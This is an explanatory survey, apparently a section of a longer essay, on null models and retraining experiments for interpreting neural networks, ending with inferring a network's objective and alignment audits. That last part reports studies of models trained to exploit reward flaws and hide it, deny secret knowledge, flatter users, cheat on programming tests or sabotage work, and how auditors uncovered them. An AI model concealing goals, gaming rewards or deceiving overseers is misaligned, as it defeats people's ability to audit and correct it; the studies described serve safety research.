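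Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, trained sparse autoencoders on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They compared each trained model with three randomised versions: one with its original weights from before training, one with new random weights matching the mean and variance of each trained matrix, and one randomised in the same way but keeping the trained embeddings. As a control, they fed the trained model random noise instead of a consistent vector for each token. In the main experiments, each autoencoder was trained on 100 million tokens, had 64 times as many latents as the model had channels, and used 32 latents per token. The results were similar when they trained some autoencoders on a billion tokens, and when they varied the number of latents for a 160-million-parameter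 model.

The team sampled 100 latents from each autoencoder and had a 70-billion-parameter Llama model write and test descriptions of them. In Pythia-6.9b, the scores for the randomised models overlapped with those for the trained model, while the control scored near chance. The gap between trained and randomised models was wider in the smallest models. This agrees with an earlier study by Trenton Bricken and colleagues, in which the scores clearly separated trained one-layer transformers from random ones.

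The most likely explanation is that text already has the structure the autoencoders were trained to find. Most words and topics are absent from any given sentence, so a token's vector can be a sum of a few directions from a large set. Multiplying the vector by a random matrix turns each direction into another, but the result is still a sum of a few directions. Heap and colleagues also found that a small random network could make its inputs look sparser, so random weights may add some of the structure. They did not determine which effect matters more in transformers.

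Trained and randomised networks did differ in how widely each latent's activity was spread over different tokens, which Heap and colleagues measured using entropy. A latent that responds to one token has an entropy of 0 bits, and one that responds equally to eight has 3 bits. In the trained models the entropy rose in later layers, as expected if the features became more abstract. In the randomised models it was generally lower and did not rise. A latent that responds only to a particular word is therefore weak evidence of learning, but a late-layer latent that responds to many related words is better evidence. The contrast was clearer in an experiment on chess games, where autoencoders recovered much more meaningful structure from trained transformers than from random ones. Heap and colleagues suggest that this is because useful chess concepts are not built into the input in the way that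 words are.

Shuffled labels give a different null model. In 2016 Chiyuan Zhang and colleagues trained image classifiers on 50,000 images with randomly assigned labels. The networks fit these labels perfectly, but their accuracy on new images was no better than chance. The architecture, optimizer and images were the same as in ordinary training, so a feature that appears with both real and shuffled labels doesn't depend on the relationship between the real labels and the images. It may still depend on the loss, because memorising random labels also lowers the loss.

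Saliency maps highlight the pixels that supposedly matter to a classifier's decision. In 2018, Julius Adebayo and colleagues tested them against two null models, networks with random weights and networks trained on shuffled labels. Some methods produced similar maps for these networks and for normally trained ones, so those maps could not have been showing what the trained networks had learned.

Neither comparison separates the optimizer's effect from that of the loss. A network with random weights has not been trained with Adam, so a large difference between it and the trained network could come from the loss or from Adam's rescaling. Massive activations would easily pass a test against random weights, but that would not show that the loss favoured their size. Similarly, GC-biased gene conversion was mistaken for selection because the null models left it out.

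### Random-matrix predictions for weights

Random-matrix theory offers a null model that does not require a second network. Suppose a weight matrix W has N rows and M columns, with N at least as large as M, and its entries are independent random numbers with variance σ². The Marchenko–Pastur law says that, for large matrices, the eigenvalues of WᵀW/N, which measure how much the matrix stretches its inputs in different directions, lie between

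σ²(1 − √(M/N))² and σ²(1 + √(M/N))².

For a 4,000 by 1,000 matrix with σ² = 1, the predicted eigenvalues range from 0.25 to 2.25. *SETOL* (2025) notes that initial weights typically fit this prediction, so eigenvalues outside the range are evidence that training changed the matrix.

In *Random matrix analysis of deep neural network weight matrices* (2022), Thamm, Staats and Rosenow found that most of a trained weight matrix still looks random. The statistics of most singular values (how much the matrix stretches each direction) matched random-matrix predictions, as did the entries of most eigenvectors (the directions themselves). Only the eigenvectors with the largest singular values deviated, and the researchers suggest that these may hold what the network learned.

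The rest of the matrix may still be useful, because the test can miss a weak pattern. In the 4,000-by-1,000 example, adding one pattern whose own eigenvalue is 1 produces an outlier at about 2.5. A pattern with an eigenvalue below 0.5 produces no outlier, even if the network's performance depends on it. As with dN/dS, a result that matches the null model does not rule out a contribution from selection or the loss.

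A departure from randomness also does not identify its cause. As described in *Random matrix theory and the loss surfaces of neural networks* (2023), *Implicit Self-Regularization in Deep Neural Networks* (2018) found that weight matrices begin as random and develop heavy tails, meaning many unusually large eigenvalues, during training. The 2018 paper conjectures that the training process regularises the network, which would make heavy tails partly a product of the optimizer. Thamm and colleagues dispute the pattern, reporting that the large singular values do not in general follow a power law, the usual form of a heavy tail.

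### What could serve as silent sites in a network

Silent sites are useful because they mutate as readily as other sites, but changes there have little effect on function. Moving along the flat directions that come from a network's architecture also has little effect on function, but gradient noise has no component along them, so plain SGD with small steps would produce no movement to put in the denominator of the ratio. Adam and weight decay do move the weights along some of these directions, but mostly as a steady push, which measures the optimizer's bias rather than a neutral rate.

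Nobody appears to have published the ratio of weight change along function-changing directions to weight change along function-preserving directions in a neural network. One way to measure it would be to add a small random number to every weight at each training step, so that all directions receive the same supply of variation. If this noise had a standard deviation of 0.001 per step, the weights would typically move by 0.1 along a flat direction after 10,000 steps. Along a direction where the loss has a curvature of 1, gradient descent with a learning rate of 0.1 would hold them within about 0.002 of the minimum. The ratio of 0.02 would indicate that the loss constrains the curved direction, much as a low dN/dS indicates purifying selection. A ratio well above 1 would mean that something besides the noise had moved the weights.

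The experimenters would have to choose the neutral directions carefully. A direction that is flat on the training examples may change the network's answers on other inputs, just as a mutation that is neutral in one environment may be harmful in another. Directions that come from the architecture are safer because they are flat for every input. The noise would also have to be weak enough to hardly change the course of training.

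A counterpart to the McDonald–Kreitman test for neural networks would need variation within a lineage as well as differences between lineages. Researchers could start many short runs from one checkpoint, each with a different batch order, and compare the differences among these runs with the differences between networks trained separately from the beginning. Before comparing the separate networks, they would need to undo differences that don't affect function, such as the order of neurons or a rotation of the residual stream, which would otherwise dominate the count of function-preserving changes.

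Either measure would still need a control for the optimizer. If the weights behind a massive activation moved much further than the added noise could explain, the loss or Adam might have caused the extra movement. Repeating the measurement with OrthoAdam, which applies Adam's rescaling along random axes, would show how much of the movement depends on the standard axes.

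## Retraining under changed conditions: what it can show

Repeating a measurement on a network trained with OrthoAdam instead of Adam is an example of counterfactual retraining. This method tests whether a network can learn a task equally well without a particular structure, while ablation tests whether a finished network relies on that structure. The results can differ because the other parts of a network adjust to the structure during training and can come to depend on it, even if the network could have learned the task equally well without it.

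### Four combinations of results

| | Networks trained without the structure do as well | Networks trained without it do worse |
|---|---|---|
| **Removing it harms the finished network** | The network relies on it, but the task doesn't need it | The task needs it, at least under these conditions |
| **Removing it does no harm** | It is probably a by-product | It helped during training, or a backup hides its role |

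Massive activations are an example of structure that a network relies on but the task doesn't need. LLaMA2-7B fails when they are set to zero, but a GPT-2 model that never formed them performed as well as an ordinary one. Such a structure isn't necessarily incidental. If two structures would do a job equally well, the loss may favour whichever one starts to form, which makes that one adaptive.

If both tests show harm, the loss very probably favoured the structure. Attention sinks in Ran-Milo's artificial task are an example.

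A structure that can be removed from a trained network without harm may still have helped the network learn, or the network may have a backup that takes over when the structure is removed. In either case, networks retrained under conditions that prevent the structure from forming could do worse. If they do just as well, the structure is probably a by-product.

### The steps of a retraining experiment

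1. Choose one condition to change, such as the optimizer or the training text, and keep everything else the same.
2. Match the final loss and the compute. Matching both is often impossible because one version learns faster, so it is best to compare the networks once after equal compute and again at equal loss.
3. Repeat each version with several random seeds. If a structure appears in half of all runs by chance, three runs will all have it or all lack it a quarter of the time.
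4. Measure the structure, using a criterion chosen before seeing the results.
5. Check whether another structure has taken over its job.

An induction head is an attention head that copies. If the current token appeared earlier in the text, the head attends to the token that followed it and makes that token a more likely prediction. *Copy-Paste Language Models* (2026) describes models with 1.7 billion parameters and a separate component for copying. They copied repeated sequences better than ordinary models did, but had only 4 induction heads on sequences of 128 tokens, compared with 13 to 15 in the ordinary models. Someone who counted only the heads might conclude that copying needs no special machinery, even though the new component did most of the copying.

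### Grid cells in networks that track position

Grid cells are neurons in mammals' brains that each fire when the animal is at any of a set of points forming a triangular lattice across the floor. Neuroscientists link them to path integration, which means tracking one's position by adding up one's movements. Several groups trained recurrent networks, which update an internal state at each time step, to do path integration and found units with similar firing patterns. Sorscher, Mel and colleagues reported in *A unified theory for the computational and mechanistic origins of grid cells* that such networks develop grid cells if their units cannot have negative activity.

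Schaeffer, Khona and Fiete (2022), in *No Free Lunch from Deep Learning in Neuroscience*, trained more than 11,000 networks to track their position in a simulated arena 2.2 metres square. They varied the architecture, the optimizer, the random seed and the format of the position output. Most networks learned to estimate their position to within 10 centimetres, but few had even one unit above the threshold for being grid-like.

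Whether grids developed depended most on how the networks reported position. Networks that gave coordinates did not develop grids. Others reported position through artificial place cells, output units that are each most active near one spot. These networks developed grids only if each place cell also had a ring of reduced activity around its peak, which real place cells lack. The ring's size also determined the spacing of the grid. When the artificial place cells had several peaks of different widths, which is more realistic, the networks tracked position just as accurately but had no grid cells.

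Sorscher, Mel and colleagues replied in *When and why grid cells appear or not in trained path integrators* (2022) that the results fitted their theory, because grid cells appeared exactly where it predicted. Schaeffer, Khona and colleagues answered in *Disentangling Fact from Grid Cell Fiction in Trained Deep Path Integrators* (2023) that the theory is about the patterns that researchers train networks to output, not path integration. Simple networks that receive no information about movement can also develop grid-like units if they are trained to reproduce the same patterns. Most of their networks had no grids even within the range of settings that the theory allows, and the best setting produced grids with only one of three random seeds.

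Schaeffer and colleagues also examined new code from the other group, in which place cells without a ring produced square lattices. They found that reducing dropout (the random silencing of units during training) or changing the learning rate or optimizer made the lattices disappear without making path integration worse.

The two sides agree that grid-like units depend on the choice of output, but mainly dispute what that dependence means. Dorrell and Whittington (2026), in *If Grid Cells are the Answer, What is the Question?*, think sensitivity to settings does not refute the theory, because the brain could use the right settings. They consider the unrealistic place cells a more serious problem.

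Networks that only have to represent position efficiently can develop hexagonal patterns, but these patterns cluster around two orientations 30 degrees apart. When the networks must also do path integration, the patterns line up, as they do within each group of grid cells in animals. So path integration seems to explain the alignment, but the hexagons can arise without it.

Ablation shows more clearly whether these networks use their grid units. In *Coherently remapping toroidal cells but not Grid cells*, Schøyen, Pettersen and colleagues (2023) trained a network with 4,096 recurrent units on a version of Sorscher and colleagues' model. Removing the most grid-like units did about as much harm as removing random ones. Removing 200 units from another group, whose firing patterns were mostly striped, almost destroyed the network's ability to track its position. Schøyen and colleagues still inferred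 from the emergence of grid units that optimal path integration requires them, but their own ablation results and Schaeffer and colleagues' networks both count against this.

Dorrell and Whittington cite an animal experiment with a different result. Removing a type of receptor from the relevant brain regions disrupted grid cells and impaired path integration, but spared other cells that respond to location. The brain could therefore rely on grid cells while the network produces them as a by-product, even though the firing patterns look alike in both.

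The number of grid-like units also varies a lot between runs. In *A simple model of co-emergence of grid and place fields*, the main run of a different model had 58 grid-like units, but ten runs with different seeds averaged 30, with a standard deviation of 19. Lowering the threshold for a grid-like unit from 0.3 to 0.1 raised the main run's count to 542.

### Neurons that respond to several features

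A polysemantic neuron responds to several unrelated features. *Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens* (2022) gives the example of one that responds to animal faces and car bodies. The usual explanation is that a network has more features to represent than neurons, so sharing neurons lowers the loss.

Victor Lecomte and colleagues proposed in 2023 that features can also share neurons by chance, even when there are enough neurons for each feature to have its own. According to *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), random starting weights can put several features closest to the same neuron, and noise or a penalty that encourages sparse activity can then keep them there. If each of 100 features settled on one of 1,000 neurons at random, about five pairs would share a neuron, while about 900 neurons would have no feature.

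Retraining can distinguish the two explanations for why features share neurons. Sharing caused by a shortage of neurons should stop once the network is wide enough, while sharing by chance should only become rarer. In this example, about 40% of networks with 10,000 neurons would still have at least one neuron shared by chance. A new random seed should also change which features share a neuron. Lecomte and colleagues demonstrated the chance mechanism in simplified models, so its contribution in a large language model is uncertain.

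Researchers also need to check that a neuron is polysemantic. *Polysemanticity or Polysemy?* (2026) points out that a neuron may seem to respond to several concepts when it is responding only to one word with several meanings. In that case, retraining would not show how features come to share neurons.

### Two algorithms for modular addition

In modular addition, numbers wrap around as on a clock, so 8 + 6 = 2 on a 12-hour clock. Earlier work had found that small transformers solve this task with the Clock algorithm, which represents each number as an angle and adds the angles. In this example, 8 is at 240 degrees and 6 is at 180, which add up to 420 degrees. That is the same angle as 60 degrees, or 2 o'clock.

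*The Clock and the Pizza* (2023), by Ziqian Zhong and colleagues, describes similar networks that learned a different method. The Pizza algorithm takes the midpoint of the two numbers on the clock face. The midpoint of 8 and 6 lies towards 7 o'clock, and the midpoint of 1 and 1 lies directly opposite, at 1 o'clock. All pairs that add up to 2 on the clock have midpoints on the same line through the centre, so the line gives the answer. The method fails for pairs such as 10 and 4, whose midpoint is the centre itself. This may be why the networks often ran several imperfect copies of the algorithm in parallel.

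Zhong and colleagues found that networks switched sharply between the two algorithms as network width and attention strength changed. The task therefore does not require either algorithm, and a modest change in architecture is enough to determine which one a network learns.

However, *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) argues that both are versions of a single, more abstract method, in which groups of neurons each narrow down the answer and the network combines the results. On that description, the structure survived the change of architecture. Researchers therefore have to decide before retraining how detailed a description of the structure to test.

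### Retraining language models

Ablation suggests that language models rely on induction heads. *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that two models, with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters, predicted artificial sequences no better than chance once all their induction heads were removed. Removing the same number of other heads did little harm. A model with 3 billion parameters did much worse without its induction heads, but still did better than chance. *Reading Without a Reader* (2026) adds that removing the feed-forward block in the same layer as the strongest induction head can do as much damage as removing the head.

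In 2022, Catherine Olsson and colleagues noticed that induction heads form at about the time models suddenly get better at using earlier text. They suggested that these heads lead to many kinds of learning from examples in a prompt. Ablating the heads in a finished model cannot test whether they were a necessary stage in training, so Şahin, Feucht and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying*, trained models with 1 billion parameters from scratch. They compared ordinary training with a condition they call Hapax, in which the loss ignored every token that a model could predict by copying what had followed the same token earlier in the text. This removed 31.7% of the 41.7 billion training tokens from the loss.

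At step 5,000, the ordinary model predicted repeated random sequences with 93.7% accuracy and the Hapax model with 13.3%. To check whether training on fewer tokens caused the gap, the team trained a third model with the same number of tokens ignored at random. It reached 93.5%.

They then tested the models on 34 tasks that required new answers, such as completing "Egypt" after a prompt had paired Greece with Athens and China with Beijing. The ordinary model averaged 20.6% and the Hapax model 19.5%. When the team excluded examples that contained the correct answer, the ordinary model fell to 15.1% and the Hapax model rose to 22.1%. A model evidently does not need to develop strong copying before it gains these abilities. The Hapax model still had some weak induction heads, so the experiment does not show that a model could gain them without any induction heads.

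In many language models, the embeddings of the numbers 0 to 999 contain patterns that repeat every 2, 5 and 10 numbers. Some researchers had taken these as a sign that the models learn arithmetic structure. In *Convergent Evolution*, Fu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) separately changed the data, the architecture and the optimizer in models with about 300 million parameters. They found the same patterns in every network they trained on ordinary text, and even in a simple count of how often each number appears.

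They then tested whether a linear probe could recover a number's remainder after division by 10. The score is 0 at chance and 100 if the probe is always right.

| Training condition | Score |
|---|---|
| Transformer trained with Muon on the original text | 85.4 |
| AdamW instead of Muon | 72.1 |
| At most eight numbers in each sequence | 77.2 |
| One number in each sequence | 45.0 |
| Context of two tokens | 40.6 |
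| Numbers swapped between sequences | 28.8 |
| Each number replaced by a random draw with the original frequencies | about 0 |
| LSTM, an older recurrent design, on the original text | about 0 |

The repeating patterns persisted through all of these changes, so they mostly reflect how common each number is. The information about remainders depended on the data, the architecture and the optimizer together. Muon was better than AdamW for the transformer but slightly worse for one of the other architectures (76.7 to 80.1). The LSTM could learn the remainders once the team added residual connections like a transformer's.

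Models that the team trained only on addition show that the task can limit the optimizer's influence. With numbers of up to nine digits, which the models had to split into several tokens, Muon and AdamW both learned the remainders almost perfectly. With numbers of up to three digits, each a single token, the results varied with the optimizer and the seed. One AdamW run eventually learned to add new pairs of numbers, and the other never did. With only two seeds for each optimizer, the experiment can show that the result varies but not how often each outcome occurs.

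### Confounds and cost

If a network learns more slowly with a new optimizer, it may lack a structure only because it has not trained for long enough. Researchers can check this by training for longer, as they did with SGD in the experiments on outlier channels.

A change can also alter two things at once. The Hapax condition reduced both the reward for copying and the number of tokens that counted, so the random control was necessary. A stricter version ignored 52.5% of tokens, including those that a model could predict from similar earlier words. Şahin and colleagues treat it as a stress test because it probably also removed useful information unrelated to copying. Changing the loss or the training text also makes the final losses hard to compare. At step 5,000, the validation loss was 2.67 for the ordinary model and 3.76 for the Hapax model, partly because only the ordinary model had learned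 to predict repeated text.

Results from small models may not carry over to large ones, especially where a structure changes abruptly with width, as in modular addition. Şahin and colleagues found similar trends in a comparison at 2.8 billion parameters. Fu and colleagues found that finished models with up to 671 billion parameters contain almost perfect information about remainders, but they retrained models with 300 million parameters, so the conditions that matter could differ in the largest models.

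This is hard to check because of the compute required. Training compute is roughly proportional to the number of parameters times the number of tokens. Training a model with 70 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens would take about 25,000 times as much compute as one of Şahin and colleagues' main runs, and comparing two conditions with three seeds each would require six such runs. Starting the changed runs from a saved checkpoint takes much less compute. But the network then keeps whatever it formed before the checkpoint, so the experiment shows more about what maintains a structure than about what first produced it.

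### What equal performance cannot show

Networks that perform equally well on one test may differ on another. When Fu and colleagues fine-tuned their models on addition, the one trained on the original text learned much faster than the one that had seen random numbers. This difference might not have shown up in a test of ordinary text prediction, just as yeast with single introns deleted looked normal until it starved.

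The grid-cell experiments have the same limitation. One proposed advantage of grid cells is that they can represent a large space with few neurons. For example, 30 cells in three groups, whose patterns repeat every 9, 10 and 11 centimetres along a line, can distinguish 990 positions one centimetre apart, while 30 place cells with one peak each could distinguish only 30.

Schaeffer and colleagues' arena contained 484 squares 10 centimetres wide, and their networks typically had 1,024 units, enough for two per square. The networks therefore had little need to represent position with few units. The results show that a network can track its position in a small arena without grid cells, but grid cells might become useful in a much larger arena or with far fewer units.

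## What internal structure says about a network's objective

Researchers often infer a trained network's objective from its internal structure. They find a structure S that would serve objective A, reason that training keeps what serves its objective, and conclude that the developers trained the network for A or that the network now pursues A. This inference is weak because training also leaves structure that the loss never favoured, such as outlier channels, and because a different objective might have favoured S just as much.

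### Training objectives and goals

*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) distinguishes what a system is optimized to do from what it optimizes for. A designer chooses a bottle cap because it keeps water in, but the cap doesn't search for ways to do so. Similarly, training selects most image classifiers for low error, but they compute an answer without searching for ways to reduce error.

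In the sense used by Hubinger and colleagues, a network has a goal of its own only if it searches through possible outputs or plans for ones that score well on an objective represented inside it. They call this internal objective the mesa-objective and the training objective the base objective. Whether a network has a mesa-objective depends on the algorithm it runs, so its internal structure is relevant to the question.

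A network's learned goal can differ from its training objective. In one example from Hubinger and colleagues, an agent is rewarded for reaching a door, and every door in its training mazes is red. The agent might learn to head for doors or for red things, and either goal earns full reward. The difference appears only in a maze with blue doors and red objects that aren't doors. If the agent learned to seek red things, a colour detector that steers its choices would be good evidence about its goal but misleading about the training objective. Hubinger and colleagues draw a loose analogy with evolution, which selected humans for passing on their genes, although many people choose not to have children.

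### When a structure is evidence

How much S should change someone's mind depends on how often it appears under each objective. If A and B are two possible objectives, Bayes' rule gives

odds of A against B after finding S = odds before × (chance of S under A) / (chance of S under B).

The last fraction is the likelihood ratio. The table shows two worked cases, starting from a 50% and a 10% chance that the objective was A.

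| How often S appears under A and B | Result | Likelihood ratio | Chance of A, from 50% | Chance of A, from 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% and 95% | found | 1 | 50% | 10% |
| 90% and 30% | found | 3 | 75% | 25% |
| 90% and 30% | not found | 1/7 | 12.5% | 1.6% |

In the 95% case, finding S is no evidence for or against A, no matter how intricate S is or how badly the network fails without it. Massive activations are close to this case, since they appear in most large language models regardless of fine-tuning. In the 90% and 30% case, finding S is moderate evidence for A, and failing to find it is stronger evidence against A.

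An adaptive structure is not necessarily informative. According to the selection theorems, any agent that can achieve a wide enough range of goals must have a world model, so we learn little about which goal an agent has by finding one. A by-product can also be very informative. For example, selection did not favour haemoglobin for its colour, but red blood is good evidence of haemoglobin.

If two objectives give the same reward for everything that happens in training, every possible structure is equally likely under both, so the likelihood ratio is exactly 1. For example, if every door in training is red and nothing else is, rewarding an agent for reaching doors produces the same training run as rewarding it for reaching red things. Inspecting the weights could not show which objective the developers intended, although it might show which goal the agent learned.

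In practice, researchers have to estimate the two frequencies by training several networks under each objective, and estimates from small samples can be far off. If S appeared in 9 of 10 runs under A and in none of 10 under B, the estimated ratio would be infinite. But a structure that appears in 26% of runs has a 5% chance of being absent from all ten, so the true ratio could easily be as low as 3.5. The ratio also depends on which alternative objectives are considered. Grid-like units are weaker evidence of path integration when the alternatives include training networks only to reproduce place-cell patterns, because those networks can develop grid-like units too.

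Several structures are not always stronger evidence than one. Two independent structures with a ratio of 3 each have a combined ratio of 9, but if one always accompanies the other, the combined ratio is still 3.

### Why behaviour leaves the objective open

A system's behaviour alone does not identify its objective. Inverse reinforcement learning infers a reward function, which scores the results of actions, from an agent's behaviour. In *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000), Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell described the set of all reward functions for which a given behaviour is optimal. The set always includes a reward of zero for everything, because every action is then equally good.

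Some of the other candidates look like real objectives. Suppose an agent discounts rewards by a factor of 0.9 per step. Now add 9 points for entering a doorway, and subtract 10 for leaving it and 1 for each step spent waiting in it. An agent that enters and leaves on the next step gains 9 and then loses 10 × 0.9 = 9, so the changes cancel. They also cancel if it waits. The agent behaves as it did before, but anyone reading its reward function would think that doorways mattered to it.

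Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, worked out exactly which reward functions can't be told apart by observing behaviour. One type of agent they considered chooses better actions more often, with probabilities that depend on how much better the actions are. Even unlimited observation of such an agent can't reveal two kinds of change to its reward function. One is the kind in the doorway example, and the other moves reward between the possible results of a single action while keeping the average the same. Perfectly optimal agents reveal less, because their behaviour shows only which actions are best.

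This ambiguity is harmless while the environment stays the same, but it can matter a great deal when the environment changes. Suppose an action leads to X or Y with equal probability, and each is worth 1 point. A reward of −6.5 for X and 8.5 for Y has the same average and produces the same behaviour. If the action later leads to X 90% of the time, its average reward is still 1 under the original rewards but −5 under the alternative. Skalse and colleagues prove more generally that an action's average reward could be anything once the chances of its results have changed. The proof assumes that rewards can depend on an action's result and not just on the action.

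Cao, Cohen and Szpruch showed in 2021 that observing an agent in sufficiently different environments, or with two different rates of discounting future rewards, can resolve the ambiguity about its objective if its choices have a certain kind of randomness.

All of these results assume that one knows how the agent turns rewards into actions. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, drop that assumption. They describe an agent as a reward function combined with a planner, which is the rule that turns the reward into actions. Any behaviour then fits any reward, given a suitable planner. For example, these combinations explain everything an agent does:

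- a reward of zero, with a planner that produces the observed actions whatever the reward
- a reward of 1 for each action the agent takes, with a planner that picks the highest immediate reward
- a reward of −1 for each action the agent takes, with a planner that picks the lowest immediate reward

Preferring simple explanations doesn't solve the problem, because these combinations of planner and reward are about as simple as a description of the behaviour itself. Armstrong and Mindermann also argue that any sensible explanation has a counterpart of similar complexity in which the reward and the planner are both reversed. They were writing about human preferences, but the argument also applies to networks.

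Internal evidence has an advantage here because it bears on the planner. If a network visibly computes a score for each of several moves and then makes the highest-scoring one, its planner does not ignore the reward. This evidence would not rule out the mirror-image explanation, since picking the highest score is the same computation as picking the lowest after reversing every sign. That doesn't matter to an auditor who wants to predict what the network will do, because both explanations predict the same actions everywhere.

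Bou, Patel and colleagues (2025), in *The Alignment Auditor*, represent the ambiguity by inferring a probability distribution over rewards. They compared the outputs of a language model with those of a version trained to be less toxic, and estimated the reward's weight on each feature of the text. Training the original model on the inferred reward reduced toxicity about as much as training it on the true one. Their method assumes a planner that prefers higher-reward outputs with some noise, so Armstrong and Mindermann's objection still applies.

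The approximation also treats the uncertainty about each weight as independent of the others. If insults and capital letters always rose together in the data, the data would determine only the sum of their weights, but the approximation could still give each weight a narrow range, making the estimate look more certain than it should.

### Audits for planted objectives

The best evidence that internal structure can reveal a network's objective comes from experiments in which researchers train a network to have a particular objective and ask others to find it. In 2025, Samuel Marks and colleagues trained a language model to have the objective of exploiting flaws in its reward, then trained it to conceal this. Three of the four teams that investigated the model found the objective, according to *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026).

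Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* describes repeating the game with AI agents in place of the human teams. A single agent succeeded 13% of the time, and combining the findings of many agents raised this to 42%. Success depended mainly on interpretability tools and a tool for searching the training data. However, searching the data does not provide evidence from the network's structure, and the developers had used the same game to improve the agents.

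Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) report the clearest success for internal evidence alone in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*. They examined 33 models fine-tuned for a narrow purpose, such as believing false facts about baking or giving bad medical advice. They ran each model and its original version on the same 10,000 unrelated texts, took the activations at a middle layer for the first five tokens, and averaged the difference between the two models. Translating this difference into words often revealed the topic of the fine-tuning. Adding it to the model's activations made the model produce text like the fine-tuning data.

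An AI agent with this information identified the general purpose of 91% of the models after at most five exchanges with them. The best agent without it identified 39% with 50 exchanges. The relative gap was wider for detailed descriptions, at 30% to 1%.

This probably works in large part because it compares the fine-tuned model with the original. Subtracting one model's activations from the other's removes whatever the two share, including structure that would appear whatever the fine-tuning was for.

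Minder and colleagues also tested whether the difference reduced the fine-tuning loss. They replaced the component of the fine-tuned model's activations along this direction with the original model's value. This raised the loss on the fine-tuning data in all three models they tested, and lowered it on ordinary text in two of them. Every fine-tuning example concerned the same topic, so a constant push towards that topic reduced the fine-tuning loss. The structure was therefore adaptive. It was also informative, because fine-tuning on a different topic would have produced a different push.

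The trace depends heavily on how narrow the training was. Adding one unrelated text for every ten fine-tuning texts weakened it considerably. When there were as many unrelated texts as fine-tuning texts, no agent averaged a grade above 2 out of 5, the level for naming the general purpose. Ordinary chat training, which covers many topics, left little or no trace. An objective that emerged gradually from varied data would probably be harder to find than a planted one.

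In *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025) trained models to use a secret, such as a hidden word or the user's gender, while denying that they knew it. They had little training data for two of the three kinds of secret, so they added ten times as much unrelated chat to keep the internal traces from being unrealistically strong. Internal tools still helped an AI auditor guess the secrets, but making the model continue a sentence such as "My secret is:" helped more and requires no access to the model's internals.

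For AuditBench, a larger comparison, Sheshadri and colleagues made 56 models by combining 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users or favouring Russia's interests, with two ways of planting them and two ways of training the models not to confess. An AI investigator made 16 attempts at each model with each set of tools, ending each attempt with ten guesses at the hidden behaviour. It succeeded 35.5% of the time with ordinary conversation alone and 58.0% of the time with the best tool, which had a second model write varied openings for the target to continue.

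Internal tools helped mainly on models that had learned their behaviour from documents describing it and had received the weaker training against confession. On these models, the average success rate was 46.9% with internal tools and 40.2% without them. The tools made almost no difference on models that had learned from example conversations, and they lowered the success rate by about 3.5 points on models with the stronger training against confession.

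Sparse autoencoders made a clear difference with one model that had a hidden bias against AI regulation. The autoencoder showed active features for AI governance, regulation and criticism of government, which led the investigator to ask about AI policy. The investigator identified the bias in 8 of 16 attempts with the autoencoder and in 1 of 16 without it, but the sentence-opening method succeeded in 15 of 16. With a model that cheated on programming tests, the autoencoder showed features for the format of programming problems, but the investigator still asked only general questions about code.

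These experiments show that internal structure can provide evidence about what training taught a network, but not that auditors can detect a mesa-objective. An auditor can identify a planted behaviour whether or not the network searches for ways to achieve an objective.

Success rates on planted objectives also give only the numerator of the likelihood ratio. The denominator is the false alarm rate on models without a hidden objective. Suppose 1 model in 100 has a hidden objective, and an audit flags 60% of those models and 20% of the rest. A flagged model then has only about a 3% chance of having a hidden objective. Detecting every hidden objective would raise this to 5%, while keeping detection at 60% and cutting the false alarm rate to 1% would raise it to 38%.

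False alarms are a risk. One tool in AuditBench changed models' activations to push them towards honesty, and the models often confessed to misbehaviour they did not have. Anthropic has designed a blind audit that could measure this risk, in which an auditor must pick out three models trained to sabotage work from a group that also includes two that were not.

### What incidental structure reveals

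Structure that the loss didn't favour can still be evidence about how a network was trained. If outlier channels appeared in 95% of runs with Adam and 5% of runs with SGD, finding them would multiply the odds that a network was trained with Adam rather than SGD by 19, but would not change the odds between two objectives. Similarly, the patches of human DNA rich in G and C are evidence of biased gene conversion.

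*Classifying the classifier* (Eilertsen, Jönsson and colleagues, 2020) tested how much of this history can be recovered from the weights. The researchers trained 16,000 small image classifiers with randomly chosen settings, including which of five data sets, three optimizers and four ways of setting the initial weights to use. They then trained other networks to predict these settings from the finished weights, and found that even a short stretch of consecutive weights revealed a lot about them.

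Weight initialization was the most recognisable setting. The choice of optimizer showed mostly in the bias weights of the convolutional layers, the constants that each filter adds to its output. All 16,000 networks had the same loss function, so the training data were the closest thing to an objective that varied between them. The data affected the convolutional layers more than the deepest layers.

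This suggests using the same optimizer and initial weights for all the networks compared in an audit. If networks trained for objective A differ from those trained for objective B in either respect, an auditor may learn to recognise that difference and mistake it for a sign of the objective.

### Structures that could identify a goal

A structure is evidence for an objective only if it would be rarer under the alternatives. The table lists the evidence several kinds of structure could provide and a test each would have to pass.

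| Structure | What it could be evidence of | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Outlier channel | the optimizer or architecture | it disappears when only the optimizer or architecture changes |
| World model | broad competence | equally capable networks with other goals lack it, if it is to identify a goal |
| Feature that a probe can read | information available to the network | editing the feature changes the network's choices |
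| Shift in activations after fine-tuning | the content of the fine-tuning data | fine-tuning on other data produces a different shift |
| Internal scores for possible outcomes | a goal the network pursues | editing a score changes the choice, and the scores predict choices in new situations |

Being able to interpret a feature is weak evidence of a goal. Sparse autoencoders find features with convincing descriptions even in networks with random weights. Trained networks can also hold information they don't use. For example, the SGD networks relied on the handwritten digit although their inner layers contained information about the vehicle. The agent in the red-door mazes may well represent both colour and shape whichever goal it learned, so an auditor would need to find out which one determines where it goes.

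Internal scores for outcomes would be the most direct evidence of a network's objective, because Hubinger and colleagues define an optimizer partly by such scores. But a score that tracks redness and a score that tracks doors look the same while all the doors are red. To distinguish them, an auditor has to edit colour and shape separately, or observe the scores when the two cues conflict.

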